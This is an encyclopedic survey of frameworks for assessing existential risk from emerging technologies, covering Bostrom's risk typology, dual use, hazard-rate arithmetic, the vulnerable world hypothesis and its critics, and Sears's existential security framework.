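# Frameworks for Assessing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies

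## Existential risk, dual use and the question at issue

Existential risk from emerging technologies is the danger that a new technology, through misuse or failure, will end human history or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Nuclear weapons are the oldest example. Later writers added engineered pathogens, advanced artificial intelligence and, more speculatively, molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom and might copy themselves. Philosophers, economists, security scholars and disaster researchers have proposed ways of assessing the danger. They disagree about how large the risk is and whether to focus on the technologies, the people who might use them, the states that compete over them, or the societies that would have to cope with the damage.

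### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its present sense in *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by scope (how many people a disaster would affect) and intensity (how badly it would affect them). Car theft is personal and endurable, while the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. A genocide is local but "terminal", because it annihilates a people or permanently cripples it. Bostrom reserved the word "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

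A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. There is no generally agreed threshold. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, set it at roughly ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, and Baum (2009) repeats these figures in his review of the book.

The influenza pandemic of 1918 was a global catastrophe but not an existential one. It killed between 1 and 5 per cent of everyone alive, which is well over ten million people even at the low end. The survivors rebuilt their lives with their knowledge and institutions largely intact, and Bostrom (2013) points out in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that the deaths scarcely register on a graph of world population over the century.

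Disasters from which humanity could recover can also be terrible. To explain why those that rule out recovery belong in a separate category, Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater loss in the step from peace to 99 per cent. He held that the step from 99 to 100 per cent is far greater, because it also removes every later generation. Bostrom calculates that a billion people alive at any time, for another billion years, comes to about 10^16 lives of ordinary length. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

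The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on the contestable ethical assumptions that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whether the person already exists or might exist later. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that it is much less clear how bad extinction is on "person-affecting" theories, which tie the badness of an outcome to its effects on particular people. Someone who rejects the astronomical numbers can still want to prevent extinction, since it would kill everyone now alive, but rejecting them affects how far existential risk outranks other large disasters.

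Greaves also explains why existential catastrophe should not be defined as extinction alone. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so the concern is *premature* extinction. Some outcomes that leave people alive would also be comparably bad, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a totalitarian regime that new technology makes permanent. These cases are awkward for a definition based on what humanity actually loses. Nobody living shortly after a totalitarian takeover could be certain that an existential catastrophe had happened, because the regime might still fall.

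The United States Congress adopted a simpler definition in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which appears in GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The Act defines existential risk only as the potential for human extinction, so an unrecoverable collapse with survivors would count only as a global catastrophe.

Other critics think Bostrom sets the threshold too high. In "Endgame Philosophy", a chapter of *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object that his typology places historical violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category. This is a fair complaint about where the concept directs attention, but it has less force against the concept itself, since Bostrom states that calling a risk endurable does not mean calling it acceptable.

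### Misuse, accident and ordinary choices

A technology can lead to catastrophe through misuse, accidents, or many ordinary choices that add up to a harm nobody wanted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made this distinction for artificial intelligence in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, but it applies equally well to other technologies.

The most obvious risk is misuse, where someone sets out to do harm, for instance by releasing an engineered virus. In an accident, a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Harm from ordinary choices, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural, is harder to see. They illustrate it with the European railways of 1914. The trains ran as their designers intended and no one misused them, but the timetables interlocked, so a government that wanted to mobilise its army had to do so quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped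 turn a crisis among largely defensive powers into a general war, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

The distinction matters because misuse, accidents and structural risks need different remedies. Governments can restrict access or deter malicious actors to prevent misuse, and engineers can build more carefully to prevent accidents. When the cause is structural, changing the behaviour of any one person or firm does little to reduce the danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Structural risks therefore need collective remedies, which are especially hard to achieve between states because there is no authority above them.

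Real cases do not always fit a single category. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed the vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that a jumpy car would look bad beside competitors' vehicles at a time when their own unit was at risk of closure. The death was formally an accident, but commercial pressure contributed to it. The American statute of 2022 is also narrower here, because its list of threats includes "intentional or accidental" ones from emerging technologies but does not list structural harm separately.

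### Dual use

Knowledge or technology is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Nuclear fission is a familiar example. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. A reactor keeps this chain reaction steady to produce electricity, while a bomb lets it grow uncontrolled. Both rely on the same physics and some of the same industry, because plants that enrich uranium for fuel can also enrich it for weapons.

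Bostrom observes that it would be possible to use fission only in reactors, which have no chance of destroying the planet. In practice, it may be very hard to have reactors without somebody also building weapons. Weapons bring arms races, and large arsenals on high alert carry a risk of accidental war. A single dual-use discovery can therefore open all three routes to catastrophe at once, and a ban on malicious use would close only one of them.

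A fission bomb needs rare material and large plants, which inspectors can look for and governments can guard. Bostrom feared that nanotechnology would need neither. He also worried that a published result in biology might itself be hazardous. His example is a team of Australian researchers who were trying to develop a contraceptive virus to control mice. They produced a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones, and the work soon appeared in the open literature. The strain does not affect humans, but the result was still dangerous knowledge, even though the researchers had a benign purpose and no plan to make anything deadlier.

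### The hazard rate

Comparing these dangers requires a way to express risk over time. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in a given period, provided none has happened before. If the yearly rate is a constant *d*, the probability of surviving *T* years is (1 − *d*)^*T*, because humanity must survive each of those years.

Suppose the risk is one in six per century, the figure the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested for the next hundred years. Setting (1 − *d*)^100 equal to 5/6 gives an annual risk *d* of about 0.0018, or 0.18 per cent. The table compares that constant rate with one that starts at the same level and halves every century. All of its numbers are illustrative calculations.

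| Yearly hazard rate | Survive 100 years | Survive 500 years | Survive 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.18 per cent | 83% | 40% | 16% |
| 0.18 per cent, halving every century | 83% | 70% | 69% |

Both cases look identical for the first hundred years. After that, the constant rate, however small, drives the chance of survival towards zero, while the falling rate leaves it almost level at just over two thirds. The long-term future therefore depends less on today's level of risk than on whether anyone can reduce it and keep it low.

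The formula can also be applied to the past. A species that faced an illustrative 0.18 per cent risk every year would have practically no chance of lasting 200,000 years. If the present rate is anything like that high, it must have risen recently. Bostrom (2013) reasons similarly that humanity has survived natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so these are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred. Humanity has no such record of surviving newly invented technologies.

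A constant rate is a simplifying assumption. The true rate may climb as a dangerous technology spreads, drop as defences improve, or jump during a brief upheaval. The probability also depends on what people can reasonably believe given their evidence, rather than being a physical property like the decay rate of an atom. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because people have to decide by what they can reasonably believe at the time.

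### A short history

The idea that humanity might die out from natural causes, with no afterlife or new cycle to follow, is fairly recent. According to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), most scientists doubted that any species could go extinct until the zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to extinct animals. Poets and novelists began writing about human extinction in the early nineteenth century, but scientists gave it sustained attention only after the atomic bomb.

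In August 1945, within days of the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell warned in a Glasgow newspaper that either war or civilisation would have to end, and that ending war would require an international authority with sole control of the new weapons. Scientists from the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that year. Its Doomsday Clock first appeared in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. In 1955, Russell, Albert Einstein and others issued a manifesto warning that hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

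Biologists faced a comparable question over recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with containment matched to the estimated hazard. Unlike the physicists who worked on the bomb, the biologists had stopped before any disaster, but they were also a small community that could still meet in one place.

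Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, extended the worry to technologies that hardly existed yet. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for *Wired* in April 2000, he argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could be worse than nuclear weapons, because small groups could use them without rare materials and because their products might replicate. He proposed that humanity give up some lines of research. Bostrom's 2002 paper supplied the vocabulary and a classification of existential risks. Research institutes then followed. The Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 and closed in 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was founded at Cambridge in 2012, and several independent institutes were also established.

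Beard and Torres divide the field's work since then into three waves. The first grew out of transhumanism, the hope that technology will let people overcome the limits of human biology. The second drew on longtermism, an ethical outlook that gives great weight to future generations, and on the effective altruism movement. The third came from contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy, and is more concerned with global systems than with ethics. They add that the waves did not replace one another and that many scholars have moved between them.

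### Five views and four disputes

Five views on how to assess the danger have come out of this history. According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, some inventions would devastate civilisation by default unless the world order changes. Some international relations scholars argue that security policy should protect the survival of humankind, as it already does the survival of the state. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect one short technological transition to decide the outcome permanently. Other researchers, including Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), attribute much of the risk to the vulnerability of societies and their exposure to hazards, rather than to the hazards alone. The fifth view, which opposes the other four, is that technological progress itself protects societies, since richer and more capable ones can buy more safety and may pass through a dangerous period sooner.

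Four disputes recur across several of the views. The first is over how many people could misuse a dangerous technology, and how many of those would. The second is over whether defences can keep pace with new means of attack, and whether anyone can influence the order in which technologies are invented so that protective ones arrive first. The third is over whether anyone can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. The fourth is over whether an assessment is improved or distorted by thinking in terms of a singularity, a supposed period in which self-reinforcing progress becomes so fast that earlier trends are no longer a guide.

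## The view that some inventions destroy civilisation by default

One way to assess the danger is to ask whether some possible inventions are so destructive that no society organised like today's could survive having them. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial. Others are grey, which *How vulnerable is the world?* (Bostrom and van der Merwe, 2021) describes as a mix of good and bad whose net effect is hard to estimate. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. He also points out that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

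Bostrom knows of no civilisation destroyed by its own inventions, though some local populations, such as the Easter Islanders, may have ruined themselves by felling their forests. European ships and weapons were arguably a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, but those peoples had not invented them.

An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site, cites Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords as an early version of this worry. In it, he asked whether a scientific society must destroy itself. Bostrom later added a definition, a classification and a thought experiment.

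### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed by the remark, he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

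Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but he could not persuade many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If he convinced Einstein, and they convinced President Roosevelt, the government could close every university physics department. But the dismissed students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would also make the discovery independently.

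A government could instead try to remove the materials. It could not ban metal, which every civilisation needs, but it could ban glass and seize batteries. Plenty of both would remain, and Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and people who wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In the version he calls optimistic, the survivors abandon their cities, give up glass and electricity, and live with police raids and summary executions. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can assemble another bomb. Even then, the knowledge would survive or somebody would rediscover it, and the danger would return as soon as people relearned how to make glass and generators.

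None of this happened, because fissile material is scarce and difficult to make. Energy was not the obstacle. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. People in 1933 had no way of knowing whether a bomb would be easy or hard to make, and they did nothing to make it hard.

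### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

That condition has three features. The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even if more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes it. The second is a limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way to solve coordination problems among themselves when vital security interests are at stake. The third is diverse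 motives. Many people and governments act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

International relations scholars use "anarchy" for the absence of an authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers states' incomplete control over people within their borders. Murders still happen even in well-run countries that try hard to prevent them. A state could not survive even a few such failures if each murderer could kill everyone in a city.

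"Devastation" means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. Nothing in modern history comes near either figure. Fifteen per cent is more than double the share of the world's population killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. The Great Depression reduced world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the world economy recovered most of that loss within a few years.

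The threshold is well short of existential catastrophe. Bostrom set it there to identify when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures. He thinks that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is an existential catastrophe, but most of the paper is about the weaker one. A technology that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave nearly seven billion people alive, so classing it as an existential risk would take a further argument that they could not recover.

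Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, because the world might leave the semi-anarchic condition. A vulnerability can also close if someone develops an affordable defence. If no defence is possible and the technology is never lost, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

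### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilisation. They differ in who acts and why, so evidence that would settle one case may be irrelevant to another.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who acts | From what motive | How the devastation happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | Individuals and small groups | Hatred, extortion, delusion, curiosity | Many separate attacks, or one that is lethal enough |
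| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors, usually states | Fear of an enemy's attack, or hope of gain | Deliberate use of great destructive power |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very large numbers of ordinary people and firms | Money and convenience | Small harms accumulate |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Responsible people who expect a benefit | The benefit itself | A hidden risk causes an accident |

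A Type-1 vulnerability depends on both how easy a technology is to use and how much damage each use does. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably escape, so this might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. If the same five could spend the year making a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. An assessor therefore has to estimate how many people could use the technology, what fraction of them would, and how much harm each use would do. Even a very small fraction can matter. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a population of eight billion, for example, one in a million is 8,000 people, although only those who could get hold of the technology would be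 dangerous.

In Type 2a, actors with ordinary motives can cause the catastrophe. By the mid-1960s each superpower had a reasonably secure second strike, meaning that it could still retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, largely because nobody could find all of its submarines. Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track, that one warhead could destroy others over a much wider radius, and that launches were very hard to detect. Whoever struck first would then have survived relatively unharmed, or might have believed they would. Leaders who wanted only to survive would have had a reason to attack before the other side did. The number of actors is a poor measure of this danger, since two may be enough. An assessor has to look at the incentives they face and how the technology would change them. Bostrom thinks a race to build superintelligent machines could have the same structure,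 if the leading developer had to choose between launching its system before it was safe and losing its lead to a less careful rival.

In Type 2b, the danger comes from the combined effect of actions that appeal to nearly everyone, though nobody could cause the devastation alone. If only one in a thousand of today's drivers wanted to drive, cars would hardly affect the climate. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that the same emissions produced 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of three. He concedes that complex life might never have evolved on such a planet. A less remote possibility is an industrial gas that is rare or absent in nature and whose effects on the climate are delayed. Useful evidence would show how large the private benefit is and how many people would give it up.

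Type 0 covers accidents. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb that its designers expected to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that this calculation went wrong, and not the 1940s calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

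Bostrom does not think an ignited atmosphere would be a clean example. The leaders of the Manhattan Project might still have accepted a 1 per cent chance of ending all life for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first, and the disaster would then have been partly a Type-2a failure. He counts a disaster as purely Type 0 only if the people in charge would have proceeded even if they had been able to coordinate with everyone else. His cleaner case is a particle accelerator that destroys the planet by starting a reaction that converts ordinary matter into "strange matter". Physicists have judged the chance of this negligible, but Bostrom thinks the larger worry is that their analysis contains an undetected mistake, as the Castle Bravo calculation did. Assessing a Type-0 risk therefore mostly means assessing the safety analysis.

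Nuclear weapons appear under three of the four headings, so the types do not sort technologies into dangerous and harmless ones. As Nielsen argues, a technology's destructive power is not intrinsic to it. Fire does less damage where there are fire brigades and fire-resistant materials, and whether a new pathogen causes a pandemic depends on how well people's immune systems respond to it.

### Restricting technology

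Bostrom considers four possible ways to achieve stability, one for each condition in the hypothesis: stop technological development, change people's motives, police people much more effectively, or govern the world more effectively.

He quickly rejects a general halt to technological development, because it would require inventive activity to stop almost everywhere and because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe by his definition. Narrower restraint is more realistic. He would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power could not make up for an easier path to a bomb. He also favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Neither measure would be enough against a lasting danger if the defence were much harder to develop than the weapon.

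In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković argues that Bostrom gave up on this route too early because he took the urn too literally. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so inventors do not draw blindly, and researchers could map the possibilities in advance, find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Ćirković compares the task to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to an owner faced with thousands of parts but is routine for a mechanic who knows how they fit together. He suggests building the map from patent analysis, expert surveys and computer models.

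Such a map would probably help with dangers close to existing technology, and Bostrom modifies the urn to allow for clues about a ball's colour. It would help least with discoveries like the chain reaction, which hardly anyone suspected a few decades before the bomb. Ćirković replies that experts have often declared things impossible that later became routine, and he places the burden of proof on the sceptic. His examples show that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that anyone could draw this map. A good map would also recreate Szilard's problem, since its readers would learn where the black balls are. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk in this way.

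### Changing motives

Changing motives is most likely to work for Type 2a vulnerabilities, where it might be enough for a few governments to become more peaceable. The ability to strike first safely would be much less alarming between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. For Type 2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilisation if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became so much more altruistic that tempting half of them took a saving of 2 per cent, the change would prevent disaster only if the actual saving lay between the two figures.

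Bostrom thinks halving the apocalyptic residual would more plausibly reduce the Type 1 risk by 5 or 10 per cent than by half. Nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be, so nobody knows how many people would have to use it to devastate civilisation. He suggests spreading the probability fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that devastation is about as likely to take between one and ten people as between ten and a hundred, or between a hundred and a thousand.

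Bostrom does not show the calculation behind his figures, but a simple reconstruction gives the same ones. Let *N* be the number of willing destroyers needed, and assume that it is log-uniform between 1 and 10^*k*, a range of *k* orders of magnitude. Let *R* be the number who exist and have access to the technology, somewhere within that range. Devastation follows if *N* is no larger than *R*, and the probability of that is

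P = log10(*R*) / *k*.

Halving *R* subtracts log10(2), or about 0.30, from the top of the fraction, so the probability falls by log10(2)/*k*. That is about 10 percentage points when *k* is 3 and 5 points when *k* is 6. The table applies the formula to illustrative numbers.

| Willing destroyers with access (*R*) | Risk if between 1 and 1,000 are needed (*k* = 3) | Risk if between 1 and 1,000,000 are needed (*k* = 6) |
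|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |
| 500 | 90% | 45% |
| 250 | 80% | 40% |
| 125 | 70% | 35% |

Each halving lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points, however many people remain. Bostrom expresses the reduction as a percentage of the risk instead, and the two figures are the same only when the risk starts near 100 per cent. In the right-hand column, the first halving removes 5 points, which is a tenth of the risk.

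Three orders of magnitude is about right for the cases he has in mind, which start with a technology that lets an average person kill a million people. Fifteen per cent of eight billion people is 1.2 billion. Causing that many deaths would take 1,200 people who each killed a million, or two who each killed a billion.

The conclusion depends on great uncertainty about *N*. If analysts were confident that a particular technology would take about 500 users to devastate civilisation, and 600 were ready to use it, halving that number would remove most of the risk. The calculation also considers only whether the world crosses the threshold. When attackers act separately and each does similar damage, half as many attackers would cause about half as many deaths. When a single attacker would be enough, halving the number roughly doubles the expected wait for the first attack, which might allow time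 to build a defence. Bostrom accepts a version of this point for the early years of a technology, when perhaps only specialists in certain laboratories can use it and better screening of applicants could make a real difference.

Ćirković adds that membership of the residual can change. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of it, which he calls the Ye Wenjie effect, after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, heavy surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch. The idea is plausible, but he supports it with the novel and scholarship on totalitarian societies, and does not measure how large the effect might be.

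### Policing and global governance

Several more familiar precautions also fall short, in Bostrom's view, because each depends on some convenient property of the invention. Secrecy fails if others can rediscover the idea. Controls on materials fail if the materials are as common as glass. The threat of punishment does not stop people who are willing to die, and caution by one laboratory or country achieves little if others carry on.

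Preventive policing and global governance differ because they act on the people and states that might use a technology, whatever it turns out to be. He argues that only these two could give civilisation a general ability to survive black balls. Policing is mainly for Type 1, and would require a state to monitor its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction.

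Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", whose parts he deliberately gives Orwellian names. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, and its cameras and microphones continuously upload encrypted video and sound. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches the feed. The officer can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own.

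He calculates that the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP if its cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, a figure he assumes without giving a breakdown. He thinks it might save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime, provided it worked as intended. Its effectiveness against a particular black ball is less certain and, he says, depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from innocent activity. Someone who needs an hour and ordinary kitchen equipment would be much harder to stop than someone who needs a year in a laboratory.

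Domestic surveillance would not prevent a safe first strike, because the state itself has a reason to attack. Type 2a therefore calls for global governance strong enough to stop states from using a technology even when they have powerful incentives to use it. Types 1 and 2b may call for it too. If one person with a pathogen could kill billions, a country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger all the others. Bostrom's standard requires only an institution that can settle the few disputes that could devastate civilisation, not a world government with general powers. Under the hypothesis, one dominant superpower could meet that standard.

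Bostrom claims only that these two routes together would stabilise most vulnerabilities. Type 0 is the obvious exception, because he defines it so that even well-coordinated people would go ahead with the technology. A world authority that trusted a mistaken safety calculation would make the same error as anyone else. It could enforce a delay, but only if somebody already suspected a problem.

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to adopt measures like these once a black ball was in view, though many people would prefer to wait until then. The superpowers both acknowledged the danger of nuclear weapons for decades, yet achieved only limited disarmament. He admits that the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent. But a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, and a discovery might be misused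 within days of publication. He suggests that states could build the capacity in advance and leave most of it switched off, though he acknowledges that this would increase the danger of tyranny.

The hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, and he says the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves it to others to weigh this reason against the dangers of surveillance and world government, and does not conclude that anyone should build the Panopticon.

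### Whether anything could refute it

Weighing the hypothesis by its probability is difficult because the words "at some point" set no deadline. If a thousand years pass without a black ball, a believer can say that it is still in the urn. If the world adopts strict surveillance and survives, a believer can credit the surveillance. Nielsen points out that even a cheap invention that wiped out humanity would not prove the hypothesis, because it would not show that the catastrophe had been nearly inevitable. The hypothesis also covers all the technologies that humanity might ever reach, and nobody can examine more than a tiny part of them.

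Nielsen thinks most possible technologies will never be discovered, because there are too many combinations to search. A black ball could therefore stay in the urn forever. The loose version of the view would then be true, but the exact version could still be false, because it requires that humanity attains the capability.

Nielsen gives the best available reply to the problem of testing, which is that a claim can be more or less plausible even if no test can settle it. Fire, pandemics and nuclear explosions all came from simple processes whose power was hard to foresee. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, each grain protected by a thin layer of oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants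 might never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. Anyone who learned the chemistry could set the landscape alight with a little oxygen and a strong spark. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable for a long time without suspecting it.

Nielsen thinks a sceptic would underestimate the difference between chance and design by arguing that, if catastrophe were so easy, it would already have happened by chance. Random events on Earth have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the underlying science can search for the dangerous ones.

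These replies justify taking the hypothesis seriously, but they do not provide the probability that Bostrom's weighing requires or a date by which anyone would need to act. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a response to the working paper, Hanson (2018) cites the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law" and doubts that anyone can sensibly weigh extreme, unlikely scenarios that favour more governance against equally extreme ones that favour less. Narrower claims would be easier to assess. For example, the prediction that "within twenty years, five semi-skilled people will be able to make a pathogen that kills billions" could turn out false, and evidence about laboratories and their costs bears on it directly.

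Anyone who assumes that there is no black ball faces the same difficulty. Nielsen's friendly world hypothesis, roughly the opposite of Bostrom's view, holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He held this belief unexamined for most of his life and suspects that many people who work on advanced technology still do. It too is a claim about every technology that humanity might reach, so a long run of white and grey balls does not establish it.

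## The view that human survival should be a matter of security policy

Governments spend heavily on protecting their states from destruction, and often set aside ordinary politics to do it. In *Existential Security* (2020), the political scientist Nathan Sears argued that security policy should put the survival of humanity first. Bostrom's hypothesis is about which inventions a civilisation could survive, while Sears was more interested in who should protect humanity, from what, and how.

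### Sears's framework

Sears wrote about "anthropogenic existential threats", which originate in human action and could cause harm ranging from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics qualify, but an asteroid does not. His threshold for severity is lower than the one for existential risk, because humanity might recover from a collapse. He called his framework "existential security". Toby Ord uses the same phrase for the goal of reaching a lasting condition in which existential risk is negligible.

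Sears proposed that security policy protect humankind as a whole, with its survival as the core value. It would rely on mutual restraint, resilience and "comprehensive capabilities", a broader category than armed force. Under mutual restraint, states accept limits on what they build or do because their rivals accept them too. Resilient societies can absorb a disaster and recover. Nation states would remain central actors alongside global political institutions, and policymakers would have to plan generations ahead.

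The table compares these elements with the two frameworks he found inadequate. The entries for national and human security describe common usage, and neither has a fixed time frame.

| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is protected | The state | Individual people | Humankind as a whole |
| Core value | The state's survival and independence | Safety, dignity and basic welfare | The survival of humanity |
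| Main threats | Hostile states and armed groups | Poverty, disease, violence, repression | Existential threats of human origin |
| Means | Armed force, deterrence, alliances | Development, public health, legal rights | Comprehensive capabilities, mutual restraint, resilience |
| Main actors | National governments | Governments, UN agencies, aid organisations | States and global political institutions |
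| Time frame | Usually years or decades | Mostly the lives of people now alive | Many generations |

Human security, the more recent of the two older frameworks, was formally announced in the United Nations Development Programme's 1994 *Human Development Report*, according to Harries and Rodríguez's *Human Security*. Its focus on individuals makes it an awkward fit for a danger to the whole species, although some of its supporters disagree. Nurse's *Human Security and Existential Threats*, for example, makes preventing existential threats to civilisation a key priority for human security. This disagreement is partly about labels, since protecting every individual requires preventing extinction.

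The conflict with national security is more serious, because Sears thought that applying the national framework could make existential threats worse. A government protecting one state judges its safety against its rivals. If it follows the usual advice and builds missiles to deter an attack, its rival has a reason to build more of its own, and a war between them would be more destructive for both and for many countries outside the dispute.

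Sears developed this argument in *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*. He held that states can no longer secure their survival separately, because weapons and other technologies now threaten all of them at once. War, military force and the balance of power might once have saved one state at another's expense, but he thought they no longer suited the means of destruction that states possess.

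### Securitisation and the great powers

Sears based his framework on securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other scholars of the "Copenhagen School" developed in the 1990s. Someone, such as a political leader, securitises an issue by presenting it as a threat to the existence of something valuable, usually the state. If the audience accepts this, exceptional measures such as emergency spending, secrecy or war meet much less resistance than they otherwise would.

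Under the theory, a securitisation succeeds when its audience accepts that there is a threat, even if the threat is not real. For example, George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had a stock of usable weapons of mass destruction, although the weapons did not exist.

Buzan and Wæver later used "macrosecuritisation" for attempts to do this on a much larger scale, sometimes on behalf of the planet or all of humanity. Sears wrote his doctoral dissertation on why such attempts keep failing. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes its abstract. He argues that the great powers decide the outcome because no world body has both the authority to speak for humanity's security and the power to act on it. The great powers can take extraordinary joint action if they agree that the technology itself is the main danger, but each puts its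 own security first when they fear each other more than the technology.

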